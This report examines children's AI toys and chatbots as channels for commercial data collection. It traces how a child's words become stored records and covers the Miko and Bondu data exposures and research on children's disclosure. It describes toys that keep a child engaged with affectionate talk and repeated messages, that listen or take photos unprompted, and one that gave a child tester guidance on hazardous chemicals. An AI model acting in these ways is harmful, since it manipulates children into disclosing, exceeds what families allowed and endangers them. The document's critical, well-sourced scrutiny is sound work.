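# Children's chatbots and AI toys as sources of commercial data

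## What these products are and what counts as harvesting

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue in speech or text. Children meet these agents in talking toys, in smart speakers and in apps on a phone or tablet. In most of them, a microphone or keyboard takes in what the child says, the product sends it over the internet to a company's servers, and software there works out a reply. The company then has a record of a child talking, often at home and often alone. It can delete that record after sending the reply. It can also keep the record and use it to target advertising, train software or develop other products, or sell it to someone else.

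The products fall into four kinds. One is the AI toy, a physical toy that holds open-ended conversation by sending speech to a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes a new reply each time. An example is Miko 3, a small robot from a company based in Mumbai. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested Miko 3 and two soft toys, Grem and Bondu, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. It concluded that AI toys collect voice recordings, transcripts and data on behaviour, that some listen all the time, and that some pass data to other companies.

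Voice assistants answer spoken requests through a speaker. Amazon's Alexa, a familiar example, has a children's mode called Amazon Kids, with filtered content and parental controls. Companion chatbots, such as the invented characters on Character.AI, act as friends, partners or confidants. General chatbots such as ChatGPT are not aimed at a particular audience, and minors use them for homework and sometimes for company.

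The law classifies the same products by their relation to children. Miko 3 and Alexa's children's mode are child-directed, meaning that their subject matter, appearance and marketing are aimed at children. ChatGPT is not aimed at children, but OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over, so children are likely to access it, which is the test in Britain's Children's Code. Other services officially exclude minors, but minors still use them. Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chat since November 2025, but a teenager who passes for an adult can still use it.

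The boundaries matter to sellers because COPPA, the American children's privacy law, covers services aimed at under-13s and services whose operators actually know that a user is under 13. Common Sense Media found cuddly, colourful toys that were labelled 13+ but whose advertising featured children aged 3 to 8.

### Three uses of one recording

Commercial data harvesting means collecting or keeping more personal data than the conversation needs so that the company or a third party can profit. Recording alone does not count, because a toy has to capture speech to answer it. Whether a recording counts depends on its purpose and what happens to it afterwards.

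Suppose a six-year-old says to a toy bear, "Nobody played with me today. Can you tell me a dragon story?" To answer, the company has to turn the sound into text, pass the text to a language model and send back a story. It needs the recording for a few seconds, and perhaps the text for as long as the conversation lasts.

The first half of the sentence may also matter for the child's safety. A filter could pick out the loneliness, steer the reply towards talking to a grown-up and alert a parent, and the company might keep that exchange for a while so that the parent can read it. Toys on sale already do something like this. When a Common Sense Media tester, posing as an eight-year-old, made a series of statements about self-harm, Bondu flagged the exchange for a parent to review. (In the exchange that followed, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing.)

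The company can also make money from the same few seconds of sound in ways that don't help the bear tell its story. It can use the recording to train a speech recogniser, and children's speech is hard to come by. The transcript indicates that the child likes dragons and has few friends, which would help anyone who wanted to sell the family a dragon story pack or a longer subscription.

In practice these uses overlap, and "improving the service" is especially hard to classify. The Norwegian Consumer Council, a government-funded watchdog, proposed a workable line in *#Toyfail* (2016), its study of three connected toys. It considered the use of children's voices to improve a commercial speech recogniser ethically debatable, but accepted that a company could at least call this part of the product, since the toy might get better. It counted using the voices to improve unrelated products as making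 money from children's data. Keeping conversations for safety needs a limit too, because a company that keeps all of them indefinitely "for safety" holds the same archive as one that keeps them for profit.

Some AI toys cap free use at 30 hours a month and sell a subscription for more. Common Sense Media fairly objects that this turns a child's attachment into recurring revenue, but it is not harvesting, because the money comes from access to the toy and not from the record of the child's conversations. It would become harvesting if the company mined those conversations to decide when and how to pitch the upgrade. *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, a November 2025 advisory from the American campaign group Fairplay, warns that a planned subscription would enable Curio, the maker of Grem, to do this, but offers no evidence that Curio has done so.

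### How many toys and how many users

The most widely repeated market figures come from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Yicai Global's *China's Booming AI Toy Industry Faces Shakeout Soon, Experts Predict* reports that the ministry put the Chinese AI toy market at 24.6 billion yuan in 2024 and forecast 29 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) for 2025. Caixin Global's *China's AI Toy Story* (2026) repeats the 2025 forecast and adds a forecast by the brokerage Northeast Securities of 85 billion yuan by 2030.

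These sums look too large for children's talking toys alone. The same ministry put China's total toy retail sales for 2024 at 97.85 billion yuan, according to Shenzhen Government Online. AI toys would then have made up a quarter of the market that year, even though BubblePal, a pendant that lets a child talk with cartoon characters, came out only in July. The ministry's figures probably include more than these toys, perhaps exports or robot pets for adults.

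Counts of AI toy makers vary with the database and the product category. *MIT Technology Review* reported in October 2025 that more than 1,500 AI toy companies were registered in China, citing the business database Qichamao. A May 2026 *WIRED* article, reposted by TraeAI, gives the same figure for October 2025. Newsgd reports 2,450 companies in late 2025, more than half of them in Guangdong province, but it uses a different database, Qichacha, and counts the wider category of "smart toys". These counts may include registered companies that have never sold a toy.

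Most unit sales figures come from the sellers. On an undated company page, Miko claims more than 700,000 robots sold and more than 500 million "interactions", or roughly 700 per robot. Spielwarenmesse's *Miko and Xplore join forces*, a trade-fair notice taken from a toy magazine, reports over a million sold. The figures may differ only because they were published at different times, and neither page cites an audit. Huawei's Smart HanHan plush toy sold 10,000 units in its first week, according to the WIRED article. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) gives the total only as "millions".

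Proper surveys of companion chatbot use exist, at least for American teenagers. Common Sense Media polled about a thousand 13- to 17-year-olds in spring 2025 and reported that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. That autumn, the Pew Research Center asked teenagers about named products and found that 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. The two results are consistent only if many teenagers in the first survey counted general chatbots they used for company as AI companions. Neither survey covers children under 13, the age group that COPPA protects.

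### Hello Barbie and My Friend Cayla

Talking toys raised most of these questions before they used language models. Mattel released Hello Barbie in 2015. The doll recorded what a child said while holding down its belt buckle, and sent the recording over the home wi-fi to ToyTalk, the San Francisco company that supplied its speech software. It then played one of its pre-recorded lines. Parents had to open a ToyTalk account, where they could hear, share or delete the recordings.

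The Norwegian Consumer Council hired the consultancy Bouvet to test the doll. Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016) confirmed that the microphone was physically wired to the button, so the doll could record only while someone was pressing it. Bouvet could not decrypt the doll's transmissions, but inferred that they included the recordings by comparing their timing with when clips appeared in the parent's account.

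Fairplay, then called the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, campaigned against the doll. Its statement *Advocates Say "Hell No Barbie" to Stop Mattel from Spying on Kids* (2015) objected that ToyTalk's employees listened to children's conversations and that ToyTalk would not name the partners who could also listen. Mattel had promised not to use the conversations to advertise to children. The campaigners replied that the script already had Barbie chatting about her sisters, whom Mattel sold as dolls.

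The Norwegian Consumer Council found that Hello Barbie's privacy policy allowed ToyTalk to share transcripts of children's conversations with outside companies for developing artificial intelligence unrelated to the doll. The policy did keep what children said from advertisers.

A lawsuit in December 2015 concerned a recording made at a birthday party. According to Courthouse News, a mother gave her daughter the doll, and a friend played with it at the party. The doll recorded the friend, whose own mother had no ToyTalk account and had not consented. ToyTalk replied that kidSAFE, a certification programme approved by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had certified the doll as complying with COPPA. The court never decided the issue. Perkins Coie's *Archer-Hayes v. ToyTalk, Inc. et al*, a page by the law firm that defended the companies, records that the plaintiffs dropped the case with prejudice,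 so they could not bring it again.

My Friend Cayla, a doll from the Los Angeles company Genesis Toys, was in shops by 2014. It was in effect a Bluetooth headset. Its microphone sent sound to an app on a parent's phone or tablet, which handled the other functions. Campaigners were concerned that the app also collected the child's name, the parents' names, the school and where the family lived, according to Silicon UK's *Nuance And Smart Toy Maker Faces Privacy Complaint*. While the doll was recording, Bouvet saw the app upload files about the size of sound clips to an address in Burlington, Massachusetts, the home of the speech-recognition company Nuance Communications. In its privacy policy, Nuance told anyone under 18 not to send it personal information, but a child could not use the doll's interactive functions without doing so.

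Genesis's terms gave it broad permissions, including targeted advertising based on personal information, but it received no data in the traffic tests. Those tests covered only a few sessions, and neither they nor the terms could show what Nuance did with the recordings after receiving them.

The complaint that four American groups filed with the FTC in December 2016 depended partly on that unknown. According to Fairplay's *Internet-Connected Toys Are Spying on Kids, Threatening Their Privacy and Security* (2016), the groups alleged that Genesis and Nuance collected children's voices without proper notice or parental consent, and that Genesis had left the Bluetooth link open to strangers. They also warned that Nuance might use the recordings in the voice-identification products it sold to police and intelligence agencies. Nuance's policy was loose enough to make this a reasonable worry, but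 nobody traced a child's recording to such a product, and Nuance said publicly that it did not share one customer's voice data with another. The FTC promised to "carefully review" the complaint, according to EPIC (2017), one of the four groups. By then, Walmart and Toys "R" Us had taken the toys off their shelves.

Cayla's script also included dozens of lines promoting Disney. In examples that Fortune (2016) quotes from the complaint, Cayla's favourite film was *The Little Mermaid*, its favourite song came from *Frozen*, and it wanted to go to Epcot. The Norwegian Consumer Council called this hidden marketing in *Connected toys violate European consumer law* (2016) and pointed out that ToyQuest, which made the app, had a commercial relationship with Disney. That relationship does not prove that Disney paid for the lines. Education Week (2016) asked Genesis and Disney about the complaint,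 but neither had replied by publication. The lines were scripted before any child had spoken to Cayla, which shows that a toy can advertise to a child who trusts it without harvesting data.

Germany banned the doll on 17 February 2017 as a disguised transmitting device, a ground that had little to do with the data trade. Section 90 of its Telecommunications Act prohibits transmitting devices that are disguised as other objects and are particularly suited to recording people unnoticed. The Bundesnetzagentur (2017), the federal network regulator, held that a doll with a concealed microphone and a radio link was such a device. Among several dangers, it mentioned that a company could use the toy to advertise to the child or the parents. It took no action against parents who already owned the doll and left them to make it harmless.

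### What language models changed

Both dolls could hold only limited conversations. Bouvet noted that Hello Barbie might ask for a child's favourite colour and then play the same compliment whatever the answer. Cayla's app picked out a keyword, and the doll recited the Wikipedia article on it. Mattel's writers had fixed all of Hello Barbie's lines in advance, so campaigners could read the script and object to particular sentences.

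An AI toy's language model generates its lines during play, so nobody can read them in advance. When a Common Sense Media tester told Miko 3 how much she looked forward to their chats, the robot said it did too and asked what she enjoyed most about them. When a tester posing as a six-year-old ignored Bondu, the toy sent several messages to draw her back. A toy with a language model can ask for more on any subject a child raises, including an unexpected remark about a parent or a fright at school. A child could confide in Hello Barbie too, and the microphone would have picked up every word, but the doll could not follow up on unexpected remarks.

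AI toys still involve outside companies. Nuance and ToyTalk processed speech for the two dolls of the 2010s, and now a model developer may supply the replies. The Fairplay advisory names OpenAI as the supplier for Curio's toys and for Loona, a robot dog, and as Mattel's partner for future toys. Loona and Miko 3 can also take video and recognise faces, which neither doll did.

Some makers plan from the start to collect data on how people use their products. The executive behind one Chinese AI pet, a product not specifically for children, told Shenzhen Government Online that the company would first sell appealing hardware and then "use high usage rates to accumulate behavioral data" to make the pet more intelligent. Miko (2026), by contrast, announced a switch in February 2026 that lets parents turn off AI conversation, and said that on future robots AI conversation would be off until a parent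 turned it on.

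## How a child's conversation becomes a stored record

A six-year-old says to a toy bear, "Nobody played with me today. Can you tell me a dragon story?" and hears an answer within seconds. By then the child's words exist as a sound file, a line of text and part of a longer document for a language model, and two or three companies may have handled them. Each copy can have a different holder and deletion date, so a company's promise to delete recordings does not cover the text.

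### Starting the microphone

Most toys wait for a signal before they record, such as a button that the child holds down or a wake word like "Alexa" on Amazon's speakers. Some toys need no signal and listen for as long as they are on.

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested AI toys in 2025 and again in 2026. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, for which the researchers bought four toys. One of these, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection long enough to test. The researchers talked to the other three in short exchanges and in sessions of ten minutes to an hour, and judged them on unsuitable content, features that prolong play, privacy and parental controls. They could observe how each toy listened, but they relied mostly on the companies' own policies to learn what happened to the recordings afterwards.

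The three working toys happened to use three different triggers. FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear, recorded only while someone pressed a button in its paw. Murray and colleagues consider this the safest design because it gives the user the most control. Miko 3 started recording at "Hey Miko" or "Hello Miko" and continued for ten seconds after the speaker stopped. Ten seconds is long enough for someone else in the room to say about 25 words. (A wake-word toy has to listen constantly as well. It normally checks the sound inside the device and discards it until it detects the wake word, but a family has to take the company's word for that.)

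Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of the same name, listened without needing a trigger. The researchers discovered this when it joined a conversation they were having nearby. It did so several times, and once commented on another toy.

Murray and colleagues conclude that Grok records everything said near it. The toy's interruptions show only that the system was processing speech nobody had addressed to it, not that anyone kept the audio. Still, if the software treats an overheard remark as part of the chat, the remark presumably goes into the transcript too, and Curio keeps transcripts for 90 days.

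Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that PIRG tested seven toys in its second round. Grok and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The change from one toy in three to two in seven doesn't show a trend, because PIRG chose the toys and changed the selection. Comparing Grok in 2025 and 2026 is more useful, and it shows that the rocket still listened constantly a year after PIRG's first report.

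Ropet also took photos of a researcher unexpectedly, even in Minor Mode, a setting that its maker claims stops the toy from taking new photos. The test does not show where the photos went, or whether the toy uploaded them at all.

Common Sense Media found that the toys it tested sometimes activated at the wrong moment and sometimes missed what a person said to them. An accidental activation can record a parent on the phone or a visiting friend, like the party guest in the Hello Barbie lawsuit.

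### From sound to text and back

After the trigger, the toy sends the sound over the home wi-fi to a server. The upload also reveals the household's internet address and usually includes a device number so the company can match the sound to an account. Encryption can protect the recording on the way, but the connection is sometimes poorly secured. To set up Kumma, the PIRG researchers had to join the bear's unsecured hotspot, and Windows warned them that other people might be able to see what they sent.

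Speech-recognition software then turns the sound into text. Some makers say they delete the sound at this point. Curio says that it retains "zero audio data" and promptly deletes each recording after transcribing it. But it also says that it uses an outside speech-to-text service, so Murray and colleagues infer that the recordings probably leave the toy before they are deleted. If so, Curio deletes only its own copy, and what happens to the other company's copy depends on the contract between them. Miko's privacy policy allows its robots to send recordings to its servers for transcription, and allows the company to use the transcripts to improve its voice recognition.

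The transcribed text may also be wrong. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over. A researcher who said "Hey Miko, dance" got an answer about how players celebrate in the game. This happened to several researchers, including when they had set the user's age to 5, and to one of them even after he had used a feature meant to tune the robot to the user's voice. If a five-year-old made the same request and the company kept the transcript, it would have a record of the child asking about a violent game instead of asking the robot to dance.

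Next, the toy company's software builds a prompt, the document that the language model will continue. The bear's prompt might begin with instructions to be a gentle character who uses short sentences, then include the facts that the child is six and likes dinosaurs, and end with the sentence about the dragon story. In a longer chat, the software usually includes the earlier turns, because a language model does not by itself retain the previous request. The model provider receives the child's sentence along with background that a parent entered during set-up. Curio, for example, lets parents enter a child's age and interests and add a "custom prompt" that influences the toy's personality and knowledge.

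Parents cannot always find out who the provider is. Curio lists four outside companies that may collect or maintain children's personal information: OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services and Kids Web Services. Miko's policy mentions service providers, game developers, business partners and advertising partners, but doesn't name them. On its website, Miko attributed "GPT" to a different robot, the Miko Mini, while a Google case study implied that Gemini helped provide the guardrails for Miko's products. If a robot uses one company's model to write a reply and another's to check it, both companies may receive the child's words.

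Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could use a web page to switch to another model, such as one from the French company Mistral. Switching would also change which company received the conversation. PIRG's researchers found no FoloToy policy explaining what data the bear collected or what the company did with it.

The model provider has its own reasons for looking at the text. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations of its policies, which prohibit exposing minors to sexual or violent material, among other things. This monitoring may protect a child, but it also means a second company is examining what the child said.

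The provider sends back a written reply. The toy company may filter it, and then speech software turns it into a sound file for the toy to play. A good reply repeats much of what the child said. Anyone who hears "I'm sorry nobody played with you today" can infer the first half of the six-year-old's sentence. These files are easy to overlook because people who worry about talking toys think mainly of the child's voice.

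### What remains after the reply

Some toys appear to forget the conversation at this point. When a researcher told Miko 3 that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what it was, the robot could not answer. In a mode that starts with "Let's Chat", it could remember such details, but only for a few prompts. This forgetting depends on what the software includes in the next prompt and does not show what the company has stored. The word "blue" may still be in a transcript on a server.

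Software with long-term memory picks out details that may be useful later, such as a pet's name or a favourite story, and adds them to future prompts. Hello Barbie could already bring up important details weeks after a child had mentioned them. The company therefore has to keep either the old conversation or notes on it. Notes are shorter and easier to search, and they can outlast the transcript if the company deletes the two on different schedules.

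Parents' apps are another reason to keep conversations. Curio shows parents full transcripts as the toy produces them, and the PIRG researchers found these reasonably accurate. Bondu also provides transcripts. Miko 3 gives parents only a summary of how the child has used the robot, but Miko's policy allows the company to make transcripts, so a parent can know less about the conversation than the company does.

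Parents' preferences about saved data are hard to reconcile, because a toy that saves nothing cannot let parents review past conversations. In a poll for Common Sense Media, 42% said that AI toys should save no data, while 27% were comfortable with saved data if they could view and delete it.

The company also records when the toy was on, for how long, and which features the child chose. Miko needs some record of use to run its "Daily Bonus", which gives a child virtual gems for each day of play. Its records, or at least the reports based on them, can be badly wrong. The PIRG researchers used the robot for more than an hour in one week, but the parents' app reported 19 minutes.

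Pressing the delete button in an app may remove a child's transcript from the main database but leave copies in backups, in error logs and with outside companies. Common Sense Media says that deletion is often incomplete or impossible, and that companies may already have used the data to train a model. Deleting the transcript after such training does not undo its influence on the model.

### What the companies add to the child's words

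So far the records contain what the child said and when. A company can also store facts that the child never stated.

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that distinguishes one person's voice from another's. A company can delete a recording and keep the voiceprint made from it. A recording can be dangerous even if the toy never makes a voiceprint. Murray and colleagues cite an expert who says that three seconds of speech is enough to clone a voice, which a scammer could use to convince parents that their child is in trouble. Daily Voice reports that a coalition of child-safety groups found toys on Amazon advertised as able to copy a family member's voice. To use that feature, a family would have to hand over a recording of an adult as well.

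Face recognition similarly produces an image and a set of measurements taken from it. Miko told NPR that face recognition is optional on Miko 3 and that the robot processes all visual data itself and never sends it to the cloud (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). The robot also has a shutter that covers the camera.

Miko's privacy policy is more permissive. It allows the company to keep biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as a face or voice, for up to three years. A U.S. Senate letter (2026) to the company quotes the policy as counting the three years from the date the user last accessed the product. If a child started at five and stopped at eight, Miko could therefore keep the data until the child was eleven. The policy and the statement to NPR can both be accurate, if the face data stays on the robot or if the longer period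 applies to voices. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, who signed the letter, asked why Miko held biometric data for so long.

They also asked about another phrase in the policy, which allows Miko to collect data on users' "emotional states". The phrase could cover a guess based on facial expression or tone of voice, or just a label on a sad sentence, and these are very different things to keep about a child.

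Inferences about development are just as vague. Common Sense Media found that the "parental insights" in toy apps, which claim to assess a child's development, were often inaccurate. Miko's report, for example, sorted a child's activity into categories such as "Cognitive" and "Socio Emotional", and its "Socio Emotional" category included a music-streaming app, a television app and an app with animated Barbie videos. A child who watched a lot of Barbie videos would therefore appear to have spent the week on social and emotional learning. The result is of little use to a parent, but the company may still store it with the child's profile.

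The parent's phone is also a source of data. In June 2026, Cybernews, a news site that does its own security research, examined the Android companion apps of ten robots and toys. According to TechRadar's *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users*, all ten requested access to the phone's precise location, six to the microphone and five to the camera. Half of the permissions the apps declared were ones that Android classifies as "dangerous" because they give access to sensitive data or functions. The apps have an innocent reason to request location, since they need that permission to find a toy by Bluetooth.

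Seven of the ten apps contained third-party trackers, which are pieces of another company's code that send that company data about the user or device. Most of the trackers reported crashes or measured app use. Two apps had advertising and profiling trackers, and one of them, the app for the robot dog Loona, also had a location tracker.

"Seven out of ten" is a poor estimate for AI toys, however, because at least six of the apps (Dash & Dot, Sphero, mBlock, Lego Education SPIKE, Ozobot Evo and Petoi) belong to robots or kits that teach coding and do not hold conversations. Even if all six had trackers, at least one of the other four must have had one, and all four may have. The result for Loona is the most relevant here, because Loona does converse with children. A tracker in a parent's app does not normally receive the child's conversation, but it can record that a certain phone opened the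 app at 8 p.m., from which an advertiser could infer that the owner probably has a young child. The presence of a tracker shows only what an app can send, so it does not establish TechRadar's claim that AI toys are building behavioural profiles of their users.

### An invented five-minute chat

This invented example combines features of several real toys with ordinary software practice. Ada, aged six, has a toy bear with a wake word and no camera. The bear's maker uses one outside company for speech recognition and another for the language model. The maker promises to delete sound recordings immediately after transcription and transcripts after 90 days.

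Ada asks for her dragon story and speaks ten times in five minutes. The bear answers each time. Near the end, while the microphone is still open, her brother Tom comes in and says they are going to Gran's on Friday.

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it | When it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile from set-up | Ada's name, birthday and interests; a parent's email address | Toy company | When the parent closes the account |
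| Ten recordings | Ada's voice, and Tom's in one of them | Toy company; speech-recognition company | At once at the toy company; under contract at the other |
| Ten transcripts | Both children's words, including any errors | Toy company; parent's app | After 90 days |
| Ten prompts | The bear's instructions, Ada's profile and the chat so far | Model provider | Under the provider's terms |
| Ten written replies | The dragon story and the bear's answers | Toy company; model provider | After 90 days at the toy company |
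| Ten spoken replies | The same words as sound | Toy company | No date set |
| Three memory notes | Likes dragons; has a brother, Tom; felt lonely | Toy company | When the parent deletes them |
| One safety alert | "Nobody played with me today" | Toy company; parent's phone | No date set |
| Weekly report | Minutes of use and a score for social skills | Toy company; parent's app | No date set |
| Device log | Times, device number, internet address and faults | Toy company; the host of its servers | After a year |
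| App analytics | The parent's phone and the time it opened the transcript | Analytics company | Under that company's terms |
| Backups | Copies of most of the toy company's records | Toy company | When newer backups replace them |

Ten short remarks have produced a total of fifty recordings, transcripts, prompts and replies, not counting the notes, logs and backups. Ada's opening sentence is in all ten prompts because the software sent the whole chat to the model provider each time.

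On day 91 the toy company has kept both its promises, but it still has the bear's spoken replies, a note that Ada felt lonely and an alert that quotes her exactly. It also has a score for her social skills, which the software calculated from a five-minute conversation with the bear. A backup may still contain a record of Tom's trip to Gran's, although Tom never used the toy.

### The Miko and Bondu exposures

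In December 2025, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote to Miko with questions about privacy and safety. After receiving the company's answers, their staff tested a Miko 3 robot by capturing the network traffic between it and Miko's servers. The U.S. Senate letter of 11 February 2026 reports that Miko had left what appeared to be all of the toy's audio responses open to the public. Anyone could download the robot's side of thousands, and perhaps tens of thousands, of conversations with children, going back to December 2025.

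The senators called this a basic cybersecurity lapse. They described their staff's testing as preliminary, and their figure is an estimate. They did not report finding recordings of the children's own voices, or evidence that anyone else had downloaded the files. But the robot's replies can reveal what a child said or did, as the bear's answer about nobody playing does. The staff also noticed that the robot contacted Miko's servers very often. The senators gave the company until 25 February to show exactly what it sent, explain why it had failed to protect the audio, and say how it removed deleted data from backups, logs and other companies' systems.

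Bondu exposed transcripts of both sides of children's conversations with its toy. The transcripts were on a web console, a site for viewing the company's data, and anyone with a Gmail account could log in. According to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, the console gave access to more than 50,000 chat logs, along with children's names, birth dates, preferences and family details. One child can produce many logs, so the figure is not a count of the children affected.

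The security researcher Joseph Thacker describes the discovery in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (2026). A fellow researcher found the open console on 10 January, emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 p.m. and contacted its chief executive about an hour later. (Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, apparently a slip for 2026.) Bondu quickly shut the console. Its lead engineer worked on repairs until six in the morning, and the company told the researchers it had itself found a few more faults in the rules that control which database entries each user can read. Bondu says it found no evidence of misuse beyond the researchers' access.

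Thacker also credits Bondu for some of its design. Nobody could use the system to listen through a toy's microphone or change what a toy said during a live conversation, and Bondu automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period. The deletion would have limited how many children's voices an intruder could collect, but it did not protect the transcripts, which were much easier to search than audio and came with the children's names and birthdays.

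## Why children tell these products so much

In August 2016, researchers in Seattle interviewed nine children aged 6 to 10, each with a parent, for *Toys that Listen* (McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues, 2017). The children had just played with Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino, a toy dinosaur that used IBM's Watson software to answer questions. The researchers asked whether they would tell a talking toy a secret. Two children said they would, three said they might and four said they would not.

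Both children who said yes also thought the toy would remember what they told it. One of them, a six-year-old boy, did not think his mother could hear what he said to it. When she told him that everything he shared with the doll would end up on the computer, he answered, "That's pretty scary." He seems to have expected the doll to remember what he said as a friend would, without playing it back to his mother. Only one of the nine children said outright that a parent could hear if the toy was recording.

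The parents knew the toy made recordings but not where the recordings went. One wondered whether the company was collecting them to analyse how children interact, and another wanted to know who could get hold of the recordings. Two said they would tell their child that the toy could record. Yet all nine clicked the "I give permission" button in ToyTalk's set-up email, and none remarked on its wording.

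Nine families from one city can't show how common these beliefs are. For ethical reasons, the researchers also asked children only whether they would tell the toy a secret and didn't invite them to tell one, so a child who said no may still confide in the toy at bedtime.

### What a conversation gets that a form does not

When a six-year-old clicks on a dragon story, the company learns only that she opened it. If a form asks for her favourite animal, the company learns that she likes dragons, but a form collects answers only to questions its designer thought of in advance. If a toy asks who plays dragons with her, she may answer, "Tom, when he's not at Dad's." The company then has a record of another child and of parents who probably live apart, which few companies would ask about on a form.

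*Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) summarises a psychological theory, social penetration, which holds that people take turns disclosing, and cover more subjects and more private ones as trust builds over repeated meetings. People also tell more to listeners who are warm and don't judge them. The paper also cites a finding that people disclosed more to an empathetic language-model agent than to a factual one. Most of this evidence comes from adults.

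*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) traces the feeling of a two-way relationship with a companion chatbot to three properties. The chatbot's replies fit what the user has just said, earlier conversations carry over into later ones, and the chatbot seems to be a particular someone. A form has none of these properties, and a diary keeps a record of the past but can't respond to what is written in it.

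### Names, questions, memory and affection

Makers often collect a child's name and birthday at set-up, so the toy can greet the child like an acquaintance. Children also exchange these details with toys during play. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) reports on two design sessions in October 2025 in which eight children aged 6 to 11 used Curio's three toys, Grem, Grok and Gabbo. One girl asked Grem its name, and when the toy answered and asked for hers, she lifted it closer and told it. A boy asked for Grok's birthday and learned that it was 28 August. Children ask anyone new these questions, so when a toy answers and asks the same thing back, a child can give their details out of politeness. Another girl was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time.

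Hello Barbie opened play with a preset list of questions, and one parent in Seattle doubted that the answers would be worth hearing. Curio's toys can follow up on what a child says, but they often lost track of the conversation and fell back on "What would you like to do today?" A girl who kept asking Grem for a story shook it, asked whether it was awake and concluded that it did not work. These toys follow conversation poorly, which probably limits what they collect, at least for now.

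Memory gives children a reason to share, because what they say today may improve tomorrow's game. It can also put them off. Dangol and colleagues gave the children unfinished comics to complete, and in one of these a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. One boy drew himself throwing the toy in the bin. A girl thought it should apologise, and decided to tell it no more secrets. Their reactions suggest that children do care where a secret goes, but a company that stores one quietly gives them no such warning. In another comic, a toy forgets a child's friends and asks for a paid subscription to extend its memory. The girl who completed it accepted the toy's excuse and queried the price, $4.99 a month. (The researchers invented both situations, so the comics are not evidence about Curio's own conduct.)

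*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), the best experiment on affectionate language, recruited 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Each participant read two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot said it cared and was always there to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice in a plainer tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings.

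In one experiment, adolescents read someone else's conversations with a warm chatbot and a plain one. Twenty-seven did not want to chat with either. Of the other 253, 67% preferred the warm chatbot, 14% preferred the plain one and the rest liked both equally. On a five-point scale, the adolescents rated the warm chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and slightly higher for trust (3.95 against 3.64). Those who preferred it reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the plain one, and their parents described poorer family relationships. This is troubling because the children with the most to confide may find the warm style most appealing. However, the experiment measured only the style's appeal, not how much anyone disclosed.

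Designers can't count on people to disclose more when a machine talks about itself. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people worked on a physical task alongside a robot that did not look human. They disclosed less when the robot disclosed a lot about itself, contrary to earlier findings with more human-like agents. However, the participants were not children, and a shared task is very different from a chat at bedtime.

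### How age changes what children tell

A 2011 experiment tested whether children aged four to six would tell a secret to a robot as readily as to an adult. The lead investigator told each child a secret and asked the child not to repeat it. The child then played follow-the-leader with an adult and with a humanoid robot, and during a break answered five questions meant to draw the secret out. The children were as likely to tell the robot as the adult and needed about the same amount of prompting, so the result does not suggest that robots are better than people at drawing out secrets. The researchers hoped that robots might one day help interview children who may have been maltreated, but they described the work as preliminary. They had also planted the secret themselves, and a child had little reason to guard it.

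Researchers at the University of Cambridge have since watched young children play with Gabbo, a current AI toy. *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), a notice from the Cambridge AI centre CHIA, describes their year-long project as the first systematic study of how such toys affect the development of under-fives. The sample was small, with 14 children from London family centres according to *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, an article in the retailer Galaxus' magazine. One five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you" (Dezeen, 2026). When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy told the child not to worry and described itself as happy, according to UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation*.

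A four-year-old who tells a toy "I love you" may think it is alive, but the remark alone doesn't prove it, because children say the same to ordinary teddy bears. Children in the Cambridge study often struggled to converse with Gabbo, which did not recognise interruptions and could not tell children's voices from adults'.

By seven or eight, children are more inclined to test the machine. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 at an American summer school designed AI versions of their own toys and chatted with them on school computers. The children sent 2,539 messages, of which 1,541 tested what the toy knew, could do or claimed to be. Nineteen children made false statements to see whether the toy would accept them. Twenty-four asked how the toy felt about them, with questions such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?"

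Testing is less of a protection than it sounds. To find out whether a toy remembers your name, you have to tell it your name, and 36 children ran memory tests of this general kind. A sceptical child may therefore supply as many facts as a trusting one. (The course included a lesson on catching the AI's mistakes, so these children probably tested more than they would have at home.)

Children also say things about themselves when they tease a toy. In the sessions that Dangol and colleagues observed, children called the toys "ugly" and "dumb", and joked about throwing one into the ocean. One boy told Grok that he was smarter than it, called it "fake" and insisted that he was in college while the toy was in pre-kindergarten. The toy's replies stayed friendly throughout. During the argument, the boy also mentioned that his school was 26 miles away. He was plainly joking about college and may have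 been joking about the distance, but a company's software could store both as facts about him.

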